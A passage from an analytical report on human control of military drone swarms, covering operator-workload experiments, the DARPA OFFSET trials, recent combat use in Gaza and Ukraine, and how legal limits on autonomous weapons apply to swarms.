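The officer sees the cluster, assumes that the swarm is ready and orders it to fly up the valley. The five drones in the cluster receive the order and leave at 20 metres a second. The gap behind them grows by 10 metres every second, so even the nearest straggler is out of range after two seconds, before the cluster passes on the order. The stragglers can now detect only one another, and they regroup around their own centre. The officer now has two swarms, only one of which has received the order. If the officer had waited 40 seconds, all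 ten drones would have left together.

This is neglect benevolence, as in Verbruggen's example of the scattered swarm. The numbers here are invented, but the effect appears in experiments. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied it in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, using a foraging task in which commands and reports arrived late. Successful operators let the swarm stabilise before giving new commands, though they did so in different ways. A display that predicted the robots' positions reduced the harm from the delay.

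Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) then tested whether people could learn when to give a swarm a new order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, participants had to redirect a simulated swarm that was already changing from one shape to another. The researchers calculated when a new order would get the swarm into its final shape soonest, and compared this with when each person gave it. With practice, people came close to the best timing. They did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree, as well as the robots' positions.

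An interface could therefore show the operator when a swarm is ready. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating this from the time since the last command, how closely the robots are keeping to the intended direction and how well they are staying together. This may work if the designers know how the swarm usually behaves. Nobody was shooting at the robots in the experiments, though, and an enemy who keeps destroying drones could prevent a swarm from ever settling.

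Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay orders about movement, but not an order to hold fire. Each drone can obey that order alone, whatever shape the swarm is in, if the order reaches it. The stragglers behind the hill would miss it, as they missed the order to fly up the valley.

### From Perdix to a mock town

Outdoor trials have focused more on making vehicles coordinate than on studying the people controlling them. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites experiments at MIT in 2006 that people described as swarms. The experiments took weeks to plan and relied on a ground computer to feed data to a few drones.

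In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake in California. The US Defense Department said in January 2017 that the drones had made collective decisions, adapted their formation and closed gaps in it. The software's coordination of the drones was impressive for its time, but the announcement included no measure of how well anyone on the ground could follow or redirect them, so it is not evidence that a person could supervise 103 drones.

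The fullest data on operators come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In six exercises, its teams used small, cheap ground vehicles and drones in mock towns on US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they firmly conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

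Each commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The mission was to gather intelligence around the buildings, find a high-value target and secure it. A shift began with a plan the team had written in advance. The commander then issued "tactics", such as surveying a particular building, and a central computer usually picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages themselves. Oregon State University, where Adams works, reports that she compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

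Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload. It produced 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, of which 377, or about 3%, were at or above the threshold. The share varied widely between shifts, as shown below.

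| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, indoors because of rain | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th | First | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | Second | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16th, remainder | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17th, 12:00, with repeated network failures | Second | Varied, up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
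| 18th, 13:30 | Both (data for the first only) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

The first commander was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones three days later, so workload did not simply rise with the size of the swarm. The comparison is rough, because the team recorded no speech on the 11th and had to fill the gap with a model. But it fits the idea that an order to a whole group takes about the same effort however many vehicles carry it out.

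The commanders worked hardest when they had to deal with vehicles one at a time. The first commander reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the computer to allocate vehicles. On one shift, the commander was told to launch only simulated drones, but the computer would also have assigned real ones, which could have endangered the safety staff standing among them. The commander therefore had to pick each drone by hand instead of letting the software coordinate the whole group.

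On the visitors' day, the second commander faced a different kind of pressure. The team wanted to get every working vehicle moving at once, and many of them blocked one another near the launch area. A commander would normally wait for the vehicles to sort this out, but with distinguished visitors watching, the second commander stepped in much sooner with orders to clear the blockages, and the workload estimates went up. Adams and colleagues do not say whether the early orders helped or hurt the vehicles' progress. An officer who has learned in a laboratory to leave a swarm alone may find that hard to do in front of senior visitors.

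### How far the OFFSET result goes

The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3%. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload and instead used an average value from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft. The estimates therefore could not show a sudden rise in visual demands, which the first commander rated as the largest part of the job, at 35% of the total. Other errors pushed the estimates up. Stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, and the algorithm seems to have counted some of this as physical effort.

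The vehicle counts can also overstate how many real vehicles one person directed at once. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles, and it counts every vehicle used at some point, not the number moving at once. Two commanders directed the 140 real vehicles on the last afternoon. There is good evidence that one person can direct several dozen real vehicles, but the claim that one person can direct a hundred together is an extrapolation.

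That person had help from other members of the team, who watched for accidents, changed batteries, ran the central computer and walked through the launch area "reviving" drones that had been knocked out of the game. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET swarm that was organised differently and lists five roles. The swarm commander followed events on the screen, a separate operator gave the vehicles their orders, and an engineer monitored the network and the health of individual vehicles. A claim about "one operator" therefore leaves out most of the staff who kept the swarm going, although these were experimental systems and a finished product might need fewer people.

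Both of Adams's commanders had helped to develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and spent several hours a week using it. Their performance is a fair test of what an expert can do, but a poor guide to how an ordinary soldier would cope after a short course. Adams also led the development of the workload algorithm, so the people reporting the result had designed both the system and the instrument used to measure it. None of this suggests bad faith, and the paper includes the sensor failures and software crashes.

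When two commanders shared the swarm on the last afternoon, they divided the town into east and west. The first felt that this reduced the workload, but the second felt that it increased it, partly because it was hard to tell whether the other commander had caused something that happened near the boundary. This was a small-scale example of the problem that arises when pairs of drones have different operators, though here both operators were in the same room.

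### Losing the power to intervene

The shift on 17 November had the most problems and may be the most revealing about human control. The mobile network that linked the vehicles kept failing, and the gusts were the strongest the team had flown in. The study's longest overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came while the second commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The difficulty came from the broken system and had little to do with the number of vehicles.

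Later in the shift, at 13:31, the team launched real drones. Some of the older ones began falling almost at once, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to recall them, but the commander's display was not updating, and nobody could use the recall override until the data returned. The team tried to order all the drones of that type home at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

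On another occasion the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the first commander recalled. The study's design assumed fast, reliable links between the commander and the vehicles, and nobody was jamming them. An enemy would try to cause these failures when they would do the most harm.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues that meaningful human control requires a person in the loop who can understand and contest what the system does, and warns that software has already filtered and ranked what operators see. The argument comes from a review of the literature on emergency and military swarms, not from an experiment, but OFFSET gives it some support, because its display showed only the discoveries the software ranked most relevant unless the commander asked for the rest.

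The trial made identification very easy. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, and a drone that read a tag correctly could look up what it represented. Software working from camera images of real objects would sometimes mistake a farm truck for a missile launcher. Adams and colleagues expect that such errors, or having to display the software's confidence level, could add to the commander's workload. The teams had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Vehicles inside buildings could not send live pictures.

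We can learn a good deal about coordination autonomy from OFFSET, but very little about whether an officer can judge each target properly before a swarm attacks it. Testing this would require a trial in which some targets are ambiguous, some of the software's suggestions are wrong, and researchers count how often the officer catches the mistakes.

### Eight drones and British soldiers

British trials have moved from using engineers as operators towards using soldiers. Defence Online (2021) reported that three operators in a mobile control station managed a swarm of 20 fixed-wing drones of five types during a two-week trial at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria. That is about seven drones each, and the operators also had to analyse the drones' sensor data. The drones made more than 220 flights.

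In September 2026 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl, reported on a newer system with only eight drones, which the British Army had experimented with for eight weeks. Two industry groups, one led by BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, supplied competing versions, and the Army judged how well each carried out representative battlefield tasks. The aim had changed since the work with 20 drones, so the smaller number need not be a step backwards. Army operators now have the test bed and plan further trials in 2026 and 2027 to help decide what to buy.

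A picture published by Janes, the defence publisher, shows Applied Intuition's pilots standing by at an eight-vehicle test on 28 April 2026. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in the *Telegraph*, describes eight quadcopters flying in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for an armoured column, and the swarm made a simulated bombing run after a human operator gave permission. If the summary is accurate, the drones coordinated with extensive autonomy, but a human approved the attack. One approval in a rehearsed demonstration shows that the software can wait for an answer, but not that the operator had the time or the information to refuse.

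Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States also programmed swarms on Salisbury Plain in 2026, under the three countries' AUKUS agreement. The drones autonomously picked out targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that up to six took off at once to scan chosen areas and send back images. The trial lasted three weeks, and the first two were for preparation and planning, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*. Such long preparation suggests that these swarms were not yet ready for a section of soldiers to use at short notice, though part of the time presumably went on getting the three countries' systems to work together.

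These are official announcements and press reports that concentrate on what the drones did. They are useful evidence that ordinary soldiers have begun to operate small swarms. Comparing them with the OFFSET study would require knowing how many people ran each swarm, how often they intervened and how often they were wrong to.

### Giving orders in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software meant to make the operator's job much simpler by turning a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many vehicles at once. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes increasingly difficult rounds, with vendors dropping out if they fail one. The software has to work with different kinds of vehicle, which, according to Defense One (2026), may come from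 different makers and operate on land, at sea or in the air.

Giving orders in plain language could shorten the interaction time in the fan-out formula. A commander who says "search the wood and stay west of the river" doesn't have to work through menus or draw shapes on a map, which the OFFSET commanders found slow and error-prone. Training might also become easier. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that the Pentagon wants any member of the armed forces to be able to give the orders.

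However, the laboratory experiments suggest that giving the order is often the easier part of controlling a swarm. A commander can split a swarm that is still regrouping by speaking an order just as surely as by pressing a button, and can do so faster. Speech also adds a source of error, because the software has to interpret ambiguous orders. With "Hold fire unless attacked", for example, it is unclear whether a warning shot counts as an attack, or whether an attack on one drone allows all the others to fire. The software could read its interpretation back before acting, but this would use up some of the time saved by speaking.

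In announcing the contest, the Defense Innovation Unit quoted Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, as insisting that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not say how the judges will test for this. A useful test would be to stop the exercise without warning, ask the commander where the vehicles are and what they will do next, and check the answers.

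The contest may also involve more than coordination. Two of the competing companies planned to use OpenAI's technology, but it would only translate voice commands and have no part in targeting, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). However, Bloomberg reports that later rounds call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". These phrases could equally describe a swarm that finds targets and waits for an officer's approval or one that does not wait.

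## Swarms in use in current wars

Since 2021 armed forces have used a few swarms in combat, most of them very small. In the best-documented ones, software coordinates the drones and a person chooses what they attack. Other drones in Ukraine appear to choose their own targets, but most show little sign of coordinating with one another. A Russian drone called the V2U may do both.

### Gaza, May 2021

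Many writers credit Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, during its fighting with Hamas in Gaza. Defense Update reports that the Israeli army had turned a paratrooper mortar unit into a company that flew drones made by Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker. The unit carried out more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of hidden targets several kilometres beyond the border.

Accounts differ on what the drones themselves did. UAS Vision, citing *The Times of Israel*, describes small groups of quadcopters in which each quadcopter watched its own patch of land. When one detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. In TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, an officer identified only as M. says the swarms also gathered intelligence and helped other drones attack. Defense Update reports that the swarms carried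 out strikes themselves, but only after the company had assessed the targets at its command post.

The drones do not choose and attack targets by themselves in either version. But the OECD's AI-generated database entry *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021) describes them as fully autonomous and claims that they attacked without human intervention after launch, which goes much further than anything the Israeli officer said.

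It is also hard to tell how much the drones coordinated. Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called them a "true drone swarm". Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, agrees that they made collective decisions but concedes that little is known about the event. Drones that each watch a fixed area need not coordinate, and no public account describes a drone crashing and the others spreading out to cover its area.

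Defense Update reports that the company could find, assess and strike a target within minutes. Part of the gain came from letting company commanders approve attacks themselves, because a request to fire could previously take hours to pass up through the levels of command. The same change would have saved much of that time for an army with only one drone.

### Three drones and a crew of three

Small drones are cheap, but *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from *The Economist* republished in *The Straits Times*, estimates that one drone can take up to six people to control and maintain. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and by February 2025 a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms.

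The best-described system runs on software from the company Swarmer. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, a typical deployment has only three drones, one scout and two bombers. The operator sets a zone for the scout to search, marks targets in its video and orders the strike. The software then decides when each bomber will attack, based on the bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. The operator can abort the mission.

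This resembles the earlier example of the filmed vehicle, except that Swarmer's bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed. One human approval can therefore cover several bombs, and software determines whether the next one is necessary. If civilians ran to help the wounded after the first bomb, the operator would have to notice and abort the attack.

To make the signals harder to jam, the system lets the operator transmit to the swarm only once a minute. If that limit also applies to aborts, a bomber flying at 20 metres a second could travel 1.2 kilometres before it received one. The operator has strong control over the choice of target but less over what happens next.

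The swarm also reduces staffing less than the phrase "one operator" implies. Its three drones need a crew of three people, an operator, a planner and a navigator. It may still need fewer people than three separate drones would, but a swarm this small does not show whether one person can supervise dozens in combat.

Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones, but its largest reported test used 25, and it was preparing to test 100. Even the 25-drone test was about eight times the size of the usual deployment. There is better evidence of routine use, because a Ukrainian officer told the *Journal* that his unit had used the technology more than 100 times. The start date is less certain, because the *Journal* reported that small swarms had been in action for most of a year, whereas *The Straits Times* dates the reported first success to September 2025, which may be when the news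 came out.

### Drones that wait in the air

Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"), a system made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, saves operators' time in a different way. It works with first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through a video feed. According to The Straits Times, Pasika's drones navigate on their own to an area that people have chosen and orbit there, communicating by radio. They attack only after the operator has identified targets and ordered them to strike.

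An orbiting drone has a very long neglect time in the fan-out formula because it needs no attention until the operator wants to use it or its battery runs low. One operator can therefore have several drones ready at once, but still has to identify their targets one by one.

An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, says that Pasika has stopped massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. That is plausible, because drones already overhead do not have to fly from the launch site after an assault begins. But it is one soldier's opinion, published beside the maker's description of its product as a "cheat code". Neither the soldier nor the maker explains what data the drones exchange by radio. If they share only their positions, to avoid collisions, Pasika's software keeps them apart but does little or nothing to divide the work among them.

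### Taking turns by colour

Russian V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. The Straits Times reports that each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next most important. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target.

The method works under jamming because no drone has to transmit anything, but it fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. If smoke hides the red drone from the orange one, the orange drone may act as if it were first and also dive at the most important target, and any drones queuing behind it may move up too. Two warheads then hit one target while another target is missed, as in the auction that jamming had split in two.

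Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can also take turns when fired in a salvo. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. The V2U adds a way for one weapon to correct another's miss.

Ukraine's defence intelligence agency says the V2U carries a small Nvidia computer for autonomous flight and target selection, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so it does not have to rely on satellite navigation, which Ukraine can jam. If the agency and The Straits Times are both right, the V2U has both coordination autonomy and engagement autonomy. But there is little public evidence for that combination. The agency is a party to the war, and it examined captured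 hardware, from which it is easier to learn what a drone's computer can do than how a group of drones behaved in a particular attack.

### LUCAS and its planned swarm

The United States used its LUCAS drone in combat before choosing swarm software for it. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone, about three metres long and costing roughly $35,000, which its designers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. US Central Command said it used LUCAS in combat for the first time against Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* dates that first use to 28 February 2026.

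Shield AI, an American company, announced on 19 May that the Pentagon had picked its Hivemind software to coordinate groups of LUCAS drones. The attacks on Iran that February came before the announcement, so they are not evidence of what a Hivemind swarm can do in war. A Pentagon official described the selection more modestly, telling Defense Daily that the Pentagon had "taken the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind on LUCAS", which describes an evaluation rather than a finished weapon. DefenseScoop reported that Shield AI declined to say whether the selection was part of an existing contract.

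Shield AI planned a demonstration with ten or more drones for autumn 2026, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software*. One operator would guide a lead drone and the others would follow it, according to HuffPost Greece, citing the defence site *The War Zone*. This resembles the leader-and-followers steering in Kolling and colleagues' survey, and the swarm would likewise depend on its leader. By November the same software, Hivemind, had flown other uncrewed US aircraft in formation and through air combat tactics, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

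The most important question is whether a person or the software chooses the targets, and the company's description leaves this unclear. The company says its drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", but also that a human operator commands the whole swarm. This could mean that the drones reroute around air defences unaided but attack only targets that a person chose before launch, or that the operator only names an area and the software finds something there to hit.

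In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a demonstration in which several drones hit targets in quick succession using Nemyx, swarm software from the American company Auterion. The Straits Times reports that the operator selects the target and the software does the rest. Auterion's head says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target.

### Drones that choose without coordinating

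In September 2026, several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and bombed it. This happened at a demonstration, not in a war. The drone worked from a map that people had drawn, according to the full title of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

The drone was a cheap munition from BAE Systems Bofors running software from the start-up Scaleout. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. The Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target it detected, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication, though a pilot stood by to take over. No army had yet ordered the system or used it in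 combat.

This drone had more engagement autonomy than Swarmer's three drones, since nobody had to approve the particular vehicle as a target, but it had no coordination autonomy because it operated alone.

Russia may already have killed people with a similar weapon. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian experts believe an operator sent the drone towards the station and its software then picked the final target, perhaps propane tanks. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

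The experts base their case partly on the lack of an antenna, but, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, that would fit a drone on a fixed route just as well. They also found Nvidia computers in the wrecks, and unencrypted files that included terrain images and code for recognising particular kinds of target. Reporters saw two such wrecks, but the article did not show the drone that killed the three people. There is good evidence that Russia is testing drones of this type, but it is less certain whether the software or a fixed set of coordinates sent this particular drone to the petrol station.

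Ukraine seems to have tried something similar earlier, in a 2024 test reported by Tyson (2026) in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, told *New Scientist* that the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which software found and attacked targets. Nobody could watch by video or call them back. According to HuffPost Greece's account of the interview, the unit later sent piloted drones, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. The unit inferred that the quadcopters had hit them. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test and called it a one-off.

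Neither account mentions the drones adjusting to one another. The Zaporizhzhia group's radio silence rules out only coordination by radio, so its drones could in theory have coordinated by sight, as the V2U does. On the published evidence, though, both groups appear to have been uncoordinated salvoes of drones that each had engagement autonomy.

| Case | Date and number | What the drones share | Who picks the target | Who authorises the strike | How good is the evidence? |
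|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza | May 2021; number not public | Said to communicate, but how is unclear | Soldiers, using the drones' data | Soldiers | Good for use, weak for coordination |
| Swarmer | By September 2025; usually 3, up to 25 in tests | Timing of each bomber's attack | Operator | Operator, though one order can cover several bombs | Fair for use (a named company and an officer); test sizes come from the company |
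| Pasika | By 2026; number not public | Radio messages of unknown content | Operator | Operator | One article citing the maker and one user |
| V2U | By 2026; number not public | Place in the queue, shown by wing colour | Software, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Apparently nobody after launch | One article for the colours; second-hand intelligence for target selection |
| LUCAS with Hivemind | Demonstration planned for autumn 2026; at least 10 | Routes, with followers keeping to a leader | Unclear | Unclear | Pentagon confirms early integration; the rest comes from the company |
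| Zaporizhzhia strike | 6 July 2026; about 6 | Nothing by radio | Software, near a place people chose | Apparently nobody after launch | Ukrainian forensic findings; reporters saw similar wrecks |
| Ukrainian test | 2024; 10 | Nothing reported | Software | Nobody after launch | A drone maker's account; deaths inferred |
| Swedish demonstration | Early 2026; 1 | Nothing | Software, within limits people set | Nobody, unless the standby pilot stepped in | Good for the demonstration; no combat use |

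### On land and at sea

Ukraine uses many ground vehicles and drone boats, but the notable cases involve single machines or mixed teams. In July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone carried a ground drone to a place from which it fired on Russian positions, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. The operation took planning, but the two machines need not have exchanged any information. In January a Ukrainian ground robot entered a Russian trench and captured three soldiers. The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg reports that a person was steering it remotely.

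Surface boats have progressed further in trials. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* describes a test in Taiwan, reported in August 2026, in which a group of drone boats identified and escorted a vessel. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s Hivemind Used In Autonomous USV Teaming In U.K. Demo* describes a trial in Portsmouth in which two boats jointly searched the harbour using radar and cameras, and the software classified a "vessel of interest". Both trials used Shield AI's software, and neither was combat.

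These boats are a poor guide to underwater swarms because submerged vehicles cannot rely on radio. None of the combat cases in the table involves uncrewed underwater vehicles. Their absence is weak evidence that nobody has an underwater swarm, because navies have strong reasons to hide underwater work and bystanders are unlikely to film it.

### Big attacks and bigger claims

Modern War Institute notes that news outlets often use "drone swarm" for any large number of drones. The label is hard to check. On 13 March 2026, for example, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, reaching targets up to 20 kilometres deep. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but strikes by several hundred pilots flying one drone each could have looked the same. Iran's waves of Shahed drones are also hard to classify. They depleted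 US stocks of interceptors without any reported coordination.

Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate. According to HuffPost Greece, Brandon Tseng of Shield AI said the company's software had raised the share of one-way attack drones hitting their targets in Ukraine from one in ten to ten in ten. A perfect record is hard to believe without knowing how many drones the company counted and who counted them. Even if the figure were accurate, it would measure how often individual drones hit their targets, which could improve that much without the drones communicating with each other.

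Secrecy can make the public record understate or overstate the use of swarms. An army that has a working swarm may hide it to stop the enemy adapting, so actual use could be ahead of what is publicly known. Governments also choose what to reveal about each other, and Ukraine has more reason to publicise a Russian machine that kills civilians on its own than to publicise its own tests. People at the same press event as Kokhanovskyy said that the Ukrainian government forbids AI at the final stage of an attack. But according to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently.

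Details also change as reports pass from one outlet to another, so several articles about one interview can be mistaken for independent accounts. Dnes.bg attributes its account of the 2024 test to an anonymous official and says the location is undisclosed, but HuffPost Greece names Kokhanovskyy as the source and places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

### Size, jamming and who chooses

Combat use only partly supports the claim that swarms need more autonomy. Software now divides work that pilots would otherwise have to divide by talking. Swarmer's bombers, for example, determine among themselves which attacks first. But three pilots could manage three drones, so the software is useful at this size but not necessary. The arithmetic about thousands of pairs of drones applies to much larger groups, whose use in combat has not been well documented. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms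 of even tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that join the drones are hard to scale up. For now, these networks may limit the size of swarms more than the operator's attention does.

Engagement autonomy does not rise with coordination in these cases. The Swedish drone flew alone, and the drones over Zaporizhzhia and in the 2024 test apparently ignored one another, yet all of them had more freedom to choose targets than Swarmer's drones or Pasika's. They all worked without a link to an operator, which fits the earlier argument that the pressure to let software choose targets comes from jamming.

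Eight cases are too few to establish that, and they differ in other ways. Ukraine's swarms may wait for orders because of its rules, in which case a change of policy could remove the wait without any advance in coordination. The V2U also seems to combine the two kinds of autonomy, so they may not be alternatives. If reports are accurate, V2U drones can take turns and choose targets without radio, so a swarm under heavy jamming would not have to fall back on human approval.

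## Legal and policy texts: which limits on single drones carry over to swarms

A swarm that waits for human approval and one that does not can run almost the same software, so rules may decide which of them an army uses. Most of those rules were written with one weapon and one operator in mind. Six limits recur in them: a person must approve each strike; a supervisor must be able to abort; the weapon must stay within bounds of area, time and target type; engineers must test it until they can predict its behavior; lawyers must review it before use; and records must show who was responsible. Most of these limits can work for a swarm, but only if they apply to the group as well as to each drone.

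### What counts as the system

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the US armed forces. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

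The other main text is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the United Nations expert group's non-binding draft of December 2025. The group replaced it with a final report in September 2026, after the United States and Russia removed several safeguards on the last day of negotiation.

Neither the directive nor the December draft mentions swarms. The directive comes closest in its testing rules, which call for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also does not mention swarms in the published summary of its own proposals (ICRC 2026). Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted in 2020 that diplomats discussed swarms only marginally.

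This leaves it unclear whether the "system" that must obey a limit is one drone or the whole group. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The GGE on LAWS draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Fifty drones that divide targets among themselves fit that description, but so does each drone with its own camera, computer and warhead. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would treat the whole kill chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

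Whether a swarm breaks a rule can depend on whether the "system" is each drone or the whole group. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Suppose drone four crashes in the valley and drone three takes over part of its lane. If each drone is a system, drone three has changed its own search area without human intervention, so the rule may forbid one of the most basic things a swarm does. If the group is the system, its search area hasn't changed, because it is still searching the same valley.

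Treating each drone as a system is not always stricter than treating the whole swarm as one. Under a limit of one strike per system, it would let fifty drones make fifty strikes. Unless the drafters specified which reading applies, a government could choose whichever suited it for each rule.

| Limit | Does it carry over to a swarm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every strike | Unchanged if targets are few or can wait; loses its effect if many drones arrive together | The number of decisions grows with the number of targets |
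| Ability to abort | Yes, if applied to the group; loses its effect if the link fails | One order covers every drone that receives it |
| Area, duration and target type | Unchanged | Each drone can check its own map, clock and target list |
| Number of strikes | Yes, if applied to the group | The drones need a shared count or a fixed allocation |
| Predictability and testing | Yes, if applied to the group | Tests of one drone reveal little about fifty |
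| Legal review | Yes, if applied to the group | Linking lawful drones can change their combined effects |
| Records of responsibility | Yes, if applied to the group | One drone may attack on the strength of another's data |

### Approving fifty strikes in a minute

Suppose 50 drones reach 50 targets within one minute and none of them can wait. A single officer who has to approve every strike has 1.2 seconds per decision, which is enough time to press a button but not to examine a picture. If examining the picture takes 15 seconds, each officer can make four decisions in the minute, so the attack needs 13 officers. If each decision takes a full minute, the attack needs 50 officers.

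The assumed fifteen seconds may be too short. An officer could perhaps compare a vehicle with a reference picture in that time, but could hardly find out who is in the house next to it.

A headquarters could find 13 officers for an important attack, but it would lose much of the staff savings expected from swarms. The officers would also have trouble judging the attack as a whole. Two of them might each approve a strike near the same clinic, even though neither would have approved both strikes.

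The difficulty comes as much from the one-minute time limit as from the number of drones. If the drones can orbit for twelve and a half minutes, one officer can examine all 50 targets at 15 seconds each. Examining them all within one minute would take 13 officers, whether the drones were a coordinated swarm or an uncoordinated salvo.

The alternative is to approve the attack once, for a defined set of targets. Suppose an officer studies a column of 50 military trucks for five minutes and orders the swarm to destroy it. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The software may prioritize the selected targets and time the shots. The swarm could therefore coordinate its attack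 on the column in great detail without the senior officials' approval. It would need that approval if the officer ordered it to attack any truck of that model in the valley. The directive thus treats coordination autonomy as acceptable in itself and applies extra scrutiny to engagement autonomy.

Approving 50 trucks as a group loses some of the judgement that separate approvals could provide. If each truck has an independent 2% chance of being civilian, the chance that all 50 are military is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the column probably contains at least one civilian truck. The officer could find it only by checking each truck separately, which would take the time that group approval was supposed to save.

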